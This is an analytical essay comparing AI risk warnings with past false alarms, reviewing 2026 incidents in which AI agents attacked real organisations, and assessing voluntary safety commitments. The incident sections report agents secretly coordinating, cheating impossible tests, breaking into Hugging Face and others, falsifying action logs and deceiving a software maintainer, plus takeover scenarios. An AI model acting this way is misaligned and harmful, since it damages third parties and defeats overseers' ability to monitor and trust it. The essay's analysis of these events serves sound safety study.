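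In an article on Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental campaigners, calls the agency's whole report highly political. It thinks it indefensible to describe the risks of genetically modified crops as undecided. It also says that the review lists the risk of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as undecided, which is incorrect. Hansen and Tickner accept that large studies found no link with autism, and they excluded the case because no regulator stopped the vaccinations. But many British parents refused the vaccine for their children, so a count limited to regulations misses the harm that a false alarm can do even if the government does nothing.

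The way the researchers gathered the cases creates further problems. Critics of regulation presumably chose examples they thought would embarrass regulators, so the share of false alarms in their lists may be higher than among precautions in general. Yet the 88 cases omit the rules on recombinant DNA, which arguably meet the definition of a false alarm, at least for the ordinary laboratory experiments that the NIH later exempted. Nor can anyone compare the four false alarms directly with the agency's collection of neglected warnings, because the collection's editors and advisers selected its topics. Hansen was also on the editorial team, so he was testing an objection to a project he had helped to produce.

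The review is more convincing when it examines particular decisions. In the late 1970s, American officials considered banning nitrites, which protect cured meat against botulism but can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. Sunstein would point out that banning nitrites and allowing them both carried risks. The officials instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical. Within a year, nearly all bacon was free of detectable nitrosamines. Critics had called the concern about nitrites one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

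The swine flu vaccination programme did the most direct damage of the four false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the outbreak fitted several theories about when the next pandemic was due. President Gerald Ford consulted leading experts, who voted unanimously for vaccinating the whole population. He later said that "you ought to gamble on the side of caution". The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December, they had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

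The vaccine programme was still not an obviously foolish gamble. It was expected to cost $135 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar economic loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7%, even without counting the lives saved. Counting the known side effects would have raised that threshold somewhat.

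The officials' worse mistake was failing to consider the alternatives properly. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long, which was a reasonable concern, since flu had spread faster than the vaccine in 1957. But according to the minutes, the committee never properly discussed the idea. Several of the scientists who advised Ford later said he seemed to have made up his mind before he asked them.

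## How AI warnings compare with what AI systems have done

President Ford's advisers had a small outbreak of flu as evidence. For years, people who warned about AI had even less, because the systems they feared did not exist. Since the summer of 2026, they have been able to cite AI agents that broke into real organisations. Sceptics can also cite a record, which starts with a text generator.

### GPT-2

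In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it, but did not publish the full version. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate spam and abuse. OpenAI first published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones in May and August. In November, it released the full model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

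OpenAI's restriction of GPT-2 is the sceptics' best case. OpenAI knew the model better than anyone else, it named specific harms, and those harms did not follow when it lifted the restriction. Altman now calls the worry misplaced. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, so a sceptic can add that he has been associated with a premature alarm before.

But the apparent lack of harm has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, the nine-month delay may have given people time to prepare, or some misuse may have gone unnoticed because readers don't recognise a good forgery. Dupuy judges a warning by looking at what happened where nobody took the precaution, which helps a little here. In August 2019, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone could download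 it for more than two months before OpenAI released the original, and no wave of fake news followed. OpenAI's restriction therefore probably prevented very little, at least in those months.

Criminals later used more capable models to write phishing messages. OpenAI had predicted the right kind of misuse but was wrong about which model would make it worthwhile. That still counts as an error, because the company's claim was about GPT-2, not AI in general. The error did little harm, since researchers waited nine months for a model that soon became obsolete, but after a few more like it the public could start to ignore warnings.

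### How AI 2027 was built and scored

OpenAI attached no dates or probabilities to its fears about GPT-2, so nobody could score them. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025, contains many dates. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and had written a similar blog post in 2021 describing the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that post could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the period.

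The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time. They described the first few months, asked what would probably happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the parts of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than a hundred readers. They say they had no particular ending in mind, whereas a screenwriter usually does. When the story ended badly, they added a second branch to show how it might end better.

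In the scenario, AI agents take over programming and then AI research during 2027, and each generation builds a cleverer one. In the worse ending, the resulting superintelligence deceives the world's leaders and kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article, quotes the neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissing the scenario as fiction.

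Marcus's label fits some parts of the scenario better than others. Anyone can check its figures for test scores, computing power and revenue as the dates pass, but not yet its account of what a superintelligence would want. The detail also makes the whole story feel more likely than it is, an error known as the conjunction fallacy.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project graded the first part of its own scenario and concluded that AI had advanced in 2025 at between 58% and 66% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the group considers that a worse measure. One clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software faults. The group had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best models were still in the mid-70s that August. If AI kept advancing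 at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The forecasters deserve credit for publishing numbers that made them look too hasty. But outsiders would need to repeat the grading, since the choice between two ways of averaging moves the result from about 60% to over 80%. The score also measures only pace, so the scenario could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about its ending, including whether the machines turn on anyone.

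The group has changed its forecasts several times since then:

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI that can program autonomously arrives around the early 2030s, superintelligence around 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates, based on new methods |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027 |

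The rows describe different milestones, so the dates are not directly comparable, but the direction of change is clear. In January, the headlines were about a postponed doomsday. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed part of that change. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made only small adjustments in August.

The main cause of the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. They now see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually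 all tasks before 2028. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so it could not be scored if there were a pause.

In August, Kokotajlo's forecast, the boldest in the group, put the probability of a speed-up of this size by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues think the model was wrong, rather than that something quite unlikely happened, but they have not settled on an explanation. Their new date also rests on several simpler extrapolations, which give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But METR's estimate of the speed-up covers only one company and is imprecise. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure at the low end would remove much of the case for 2027. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some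 people are overreacting.

A government should not plan around a single year predicted by a group whose dates have moved this much within ten months. Treating the scenario as refuted, as many people did in January, would be just as unwise. But the group's evidence is about speed, which matters much less if the systems do what their developers want.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company without anyone telling them to. The two detailed accounts of the attack are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is by two members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

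During training in May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store. One internal team noticed some of this late that month. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test in progress did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity brought the store down. The security team rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The people leading the response did not realise how the agents had been using them. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

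One of these tests, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability. An agent has to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret code. In perhaps 30% to 40% of the programs, the agent can't get the code through that weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198.

Agents with impossible tasks found one another again while looking for ways to cheat. Around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the exercise. But they had read the public paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would reject codes obtained the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the code, not how the agents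 got it, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and into an account on another service. Later they took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

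Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop others from moving private data.

Amodei's remark that agents sacrificed themselves for the group is accurate only in the narrow sense that they gave up their own chance of passing the test. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would give the others useful information, and agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also found falsified records of agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These were small trials, and whenever an agent explained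 its reasons, its aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than a person.

The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They agreed its scope with OpenAI, and it did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not question the model behind about 95% of the attackers. The records were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have caught one. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently, so the main events are not in doubt, but the more detailed claims about motives are less certain.

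### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and a government institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that, in six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations. Irregular, an outside testing company, had mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet, although Claude's instructions said it had no connection.

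The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, convinced itself that it wasn't, and published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

Meta's case came from the same mistake by Irregular. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model broke into another company, and Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reports that it changed some of that company's internal systems. Irregular told Reuters that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. In other words, the test environment had not been sealed, so the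 model did not have to break out of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave agents a hacking exercise and deliberately left them connected to the internet. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute says that deception of this kind had until recently been "largely theoretical".

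Measured rates of such behaviour vary widely. The institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The first rate is almost 2,000 times the second, mostly because the institute studied one very hard exercise with an open connection, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could conceivably have got online. All these tests also reward persistence in hacking, and the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. When OpenAI later gave a model the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT, its tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold.

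### Negligence or bad behaviour

Negligence explains the worst incident much better than a publicity stunt does, because the victim reported it before OpenAI knew it was responsible. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off powerful products. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told Fortune that she was "taken aback" by how long the developers took to notice (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

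The organisations have largely conceded the point. OpenAI had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The AI Security Institute admits that it judged open internet access acceptable for older models and did not reconsider soon enough.

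Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models do what people intend. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. It named two faults in the models: explaining away evidence that a target was real, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

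The later account is more convincing. People carelessly left the connection open, which explains how the agents could reach real companies, but not why one model stopped when it realised where it was and another did not. The comparison between the models is weak evidence because there were only a handful of runs, but OpenAI's case supports the same conclusion. There, the agents had to break out of a sealed environment using flaws nobody knew about, and many of them wrote that they should not be doing it.

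These incidents don't look much like *Terminator*, because the agents were trying to pass a test and showed no hatred of people or plan to rule them. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls what they did "genie behavior", after the spirit in folk tales who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

Negligence is also a less reassuring explanation than it sounds, because three leading developers, a specialist testing company and a government institute all made serious mistakes within a few months. A safety plan should therefore not assume that operators will be careful. The explanation does, however, favour better containment and monitoring over a halt to development. Amodei took the attack as a reason to slow down, whereas Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach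 caused by one of its models* (2026) that safety requires openness and "broad access to AI for every defender".

### From one swarm to the entire internet

Amodei's warning that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months of September 2026 starts from these events and then goes well beyond them. The observed and the imagined parts can be separated:

| Part of the warning | Evidence by December 2026 |
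|---|---|
| Agents cooperate without permission | Observed among about 1,200 agents |
| They attack outsiders nobody told them to attack | Observed at several organisations |
| They keep their hold when people try to remove them | Observed only in part |
| They become capable enough to seize the internet by September 2027 | Assumed |
| They behave as badly as the agents of July | Assumed |
| Defenders fail to keep up | Assumed |

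The evidence for the third part is mixed. The agents found new ways to get online soon after OpenAI rebuilt the software store, but the attack on Hugging Face faded on 12 and 13 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had ended. A persistent botnet would have to survive without its developer's cooperation.

The fifth part may be the most doubtful. Amodei supposes a swarm with greater capabilities and "a similar level of *misalignment*", but developers are working to reduce it. OpenAI now trains its models to stop when a task is impossible, and Anthropic's newest model was the one that stopped. But OpenAI also found that unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run, so behaviour does not improve by itself.

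The sixth part depends on a race between attackers and defenders who use the same models. OpenAI argues that these models can help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. For this to work, developers would have to give defenders access early enough, and small organisations would have to install the fixes.

The chain does not have to be likely to matter, though a sceptic can fairly call it speculative. If each of the last four parts has an even chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of the whole chain is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. In the earlier illustration, a $100 million safeguard was worth buying if the chance of such a botnet exceeded 0.5%. A sceptic who gave the four parts equal chances would have to put each below about 27% to get under that threshold, and some security engineers may well do so.

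Other forecasters have named similar dates. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, according to Zvi. But he and the AI Futures Project were both responding to METR's report on Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". The term fits because the attack shows that agents can organise themselves and do harm nobody asked for. How far a stronger swarm would go is still a matter of judgment.

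### Whether stories about hostile AI make AI worse

Cautionary tales about AI could change the technology itself, which a film about nuclear power such as *The China Syndrome* could not. A language model learns from enormous amounts of text, including novels about murderous machines and essays on how an AI might deceive its makers. If it picks up the behaviour they describe, people who warn of hostile AI are helping to create it. That would be the opposite of what Jonas intended, since he wanted prophecies of doom to prevent their own fulfilment.

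Researchers have tested this by changing models' training data. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. They wrote one set of artificial documents describing Claude as a model that often cheats this way and another describing it as a model that never does. Neither set contained worked examples of cheating. Models trained on the first set became somewhat more inclined to flatter users and reason deceptively, and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests that checked their code. Models trained on the second set cheated no more than before, and sometimes less. Further training similar to that used for commercial models removed the most serious behaviour.

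In January 2026, Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues followed with a larger experiment, *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the amount and content of the text about AI in the training data. They then described situations in which an AI could act well or badly and asked the models to choose. A model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time. That rate rose to about half with extra documents about badly behaved AI, fell to about a third when the researchers removed most discussion of AI, and fell to 9% with extra documents about well-behaved AI. Later training to turn the models into helpful assistants reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

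So the claim has some truth, at least for small models answering short questions. But the researchers wrote the extra documents for the experiment and trained the models on a high concentration of them, whereas a few novels would be a tiny share of ordinary training data. They also didn't test fiction separately. Much of the writing about dangerous AI on the internet is news, research and argument, so it would make very little difference if a novelist stopped writing about robots.

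There is also no good evidence that stories caused the incidents of 2026. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to training that had rewarded cheating, to agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and to habits of cooperation that spread from tasks where OpenAI had allowed it. Anthropic tested the first cause directly by training a large model on 80 real exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had behaved far less badly before this training. The model had presumably been trained on the same science fiction in both cases, so the stories cannot account for the difference, though they may have supplied some of the ideas.

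Even if stories do contribute, the developer decides what its model is trained on. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding accounts of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing all discussion of AI. A company worried about the influence of *Terminator* can add such accounts to its training data without asking anyone to stop writing about the danger.

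## Whether developers restrain themselves without legal force

A developer can delay a release, search for dangerous behaviour and let inspectors in without a law requiring it. The leading AI companies have promised such things several times since 2023, so people can now judge them by their record. An act is good evidence of restraint if the company stood to gain by doing otherwise and outsiders can confirm it happened, but few acts so far meet both conditions.

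### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and four other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, but the White House created no way to check whether the companies kept them.

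Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check for themselves. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met each one. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Anthropic second with 80%, while Apple came last with 13%. Scores on individual indicators varied even more:

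| What the company promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what its models can do | 16 |
| Report what people should not use them for | 15 |
| Test for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Give its trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

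Every company described what its models can do, which also helps advertise them. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and they have good reasons to keep security details private. On other points the scoring was generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse undetectable. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, in many cases because their products did not generate either.

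The study also has no baseline, so it cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group was already working in ways that suited the commitments. The vague wording also makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise. Two researchers scored every company separately and disagreed roughly a quarter of the time, partly because they could not tell what a company had to do to "advance privacy", for example.

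### Promises that companies rewrote

Companies have also published their own safety policies and then changed them. In September 2023, Anthropic announced a policy with numbered safety levels that require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The company promised to define level 4 by the time it had a model at level 3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections, after its testers found that the model might help novices make biological weapons.

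Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not kept its promise about level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy specified which abilities would trigger level 4. But the current policy did not include the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that Anthropic had also originally promised. Anthropic discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but did not mention it in the main list of revisions.

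Karnofsky (2024) defends such revisions in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that nobody understands the risks well enough to write a finished policy, and that proper research could take decades. He therefore thinks companies should publish rough versions, notice what goes wrong and improve them, much as they do with their products. He would like critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions.

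This is reasonable, and a company that could never revise its promises would make fewer of them. But a promise restrains a company only when keeping it has become inconvenient, and Anthropic dropped this one before it was due. The change may have been an improvement, though under a law Anthropic would have had to convince someone outside the company of that.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page agreement after lunch at the White House. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* lists the signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The five companies other than Nvidia are the frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks.

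News reports use different names for the same agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it a "Super Intelligence" safety accord, while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

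Each company agrees to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The accord names cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
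4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible because each layer can catch failures in the one before it. For example, a good internal team at OpenAI would have asked why the company was not running its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

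The accord has no legal force, sets no penalties, gives no agency the job of supervising it and does not name the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding", and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other" in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding stricter rules. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to sidestep new rules. Still, the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify" the four steps in law or regulation later.

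Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them and open to public checking. The accord suits its signatories better than the 2023 promises, which also applied to companies that hardly developed models. But it is not much more precise, because companies can disagree about what makes a control "robust".

On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed to add deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

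Public checking remains the weakest part of the accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length, and in the passage on auditors, they report to the board committee and have no duty to publish their findings. In January, citizens may be able to confirm that a company has hired an auditor without learning what the auditor found.

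### Amodei's three steps

Amodei had proposed something more ambitious about two weeks before he signed the accord. In the September essay that opened the argument over who should pace AI, Amodei set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
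2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without adequate checks.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step and asked governments to require the other companies to do the same. The second step also needs government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, and the third is up to governments. A company can therefore take only the first step alone. That step also makes the other two more feasible, since no company will slow down for long if it cannot tell whether its rivals have slowed down too.

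Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks the pause some people demanded in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can investigate, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Such a delay would avoid the earlier objection to delays in which nobody learns anything, provided that companies use the time for safety research.

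### Who pays the evaluators

Karpf thinks all three steps sound appealing in the abstract, but that the first would fail in practice. He asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors have offered top engineers tens or hundreds of millions. If evaluators earned similar salaries, he expects the money would come from people with a large stake in Anthropic. He also expects that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees doing the same work beside them would eventually apply for jobs at the company.

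Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it under threat of heavy fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

METR, the non-profit that now has six people inside Anthropic, is the best answer to his question about money. Donations and a small contract with the European Union's AI Office fund it. It has never accepted funding from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of frontier developers. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised commitments of about $71 million, enough to pay 177 people $400,000 each for a year. It could match Anthropic's entry-level salaries, but not the offers to star engineers. Infobae's *Anthropic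 concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic says evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess.

METR does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. A company that disliked a report could withdraw the free computing and the desks.

The Enron comparison fits the White House accord better than it fits METR. Enron chose and paid Andersen, which earned $52 million from the company in 2000, about half of it for non-audit work. Under the accord, each developer also hires its own auditor. But American law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, so the scandal also shows that compulsory audits can fail when the company being audited pays the auditor. Karpf's remedy of government enforcement would therefore also need a rule about how auditors are paid.

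Donations do not solve the problem of industry jobs. Few people are qualified to evaluate frontier models, and many of them know one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, is married to Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's board. That does not suggest that either behaved improperly, and the investigation included much that embarrassed OpenAI. But the state can set rules for such situations that a non-profit would struggle to enforce. For example, American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined for a year after they leave their agency.

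Karpf is also right that evaluators without legal powers have little recourse. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic admits the comparison with bank examiners is imperfect. Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory, so he and Karpf disagree mainly about how much voluntary evaluation is worth in the meantime. Voluntary evaluation has already produced some useful work. In two three-week exercises in 2026, outside testers tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their agents, and found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies.

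### What evaluators may publish

An evaluator that can only influence developers by publishing its findings needs to be free to publish them. Anthropic's Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports and said it only removes confidential information.

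The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were better. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that the company cannot veto METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a removal. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Newer evaluators get less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So an evaluator has to earn its independence from the company it evaluates, which could discourage harsh criticism early on.

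METR's report of 5 November on the speed of Anthropic's progress showed how much even a narrow right to remove information can matter. Four researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version because it considered the evidence proprietary and potentially useful to competitors trying to speed up their own research. The report has changed several prominent forecasts, but the public cannot examine much of the evidence for its conclusion.

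Anthropic's reason is a fair one, because its rivals could use the details to go faster, which would defeat the purpose of pacing. Evaluators can also leak information by accident. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. A private evaluator that cannot publish its evidence can only ask people to trust its judgment, whereas a government inspector with security clearance and a legal duty of confidentiality could see the evidence and act on it without publishing it.

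### Delays and what they achieve

A company gives up much more by slowing down than by letting inspectors in. Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and related work, that more than 100 others will follow, and that the company has found and corrected over 18,000 internal security problems.

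The best reason to believe that the delay is real comes from Tech Trenches, the blog that complained that outsiders cannot check the dates. It reports that Anthropic had already told potential investors in October, in the document for its share offering, that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month". The delay was voluntary, but the claim is credible largely because a false statement in that document would carry legal risk under securities law. Even this hostile critic therefore accepts that there was some delay.

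A voluntary delay by one developer may not postpone dangerous capabilities by much. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's delay as postponing them by a median of two to three days, presumably in part because Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research. Competition also limits what one company can achieve. Suppose Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability ten days before its closest rival. If Anthropic alone waits six weeks, the capability arrives only ten days later, and the rival is now more than a month ahead. If both wait, it arrives six weeks later and Anthropic keeps its lead. A company that restrains itself alone therefore gives up much more than the public gains, unless it uses the time to make its own models safer.

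Diario TI reports that Amodei would like a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days, which suggests how far a company will go on its own. The company presents its new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and it alone decides which research counts as safety work.

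Holding back a finished product is a clearer sacrifice than starting a training run late, because customers and competitors can notice it much more easily. Tech Trenches recalls that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June 2026, and that Amodei later said this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". OpenAI made a similar sacrifice when it halted a rollout in late September.

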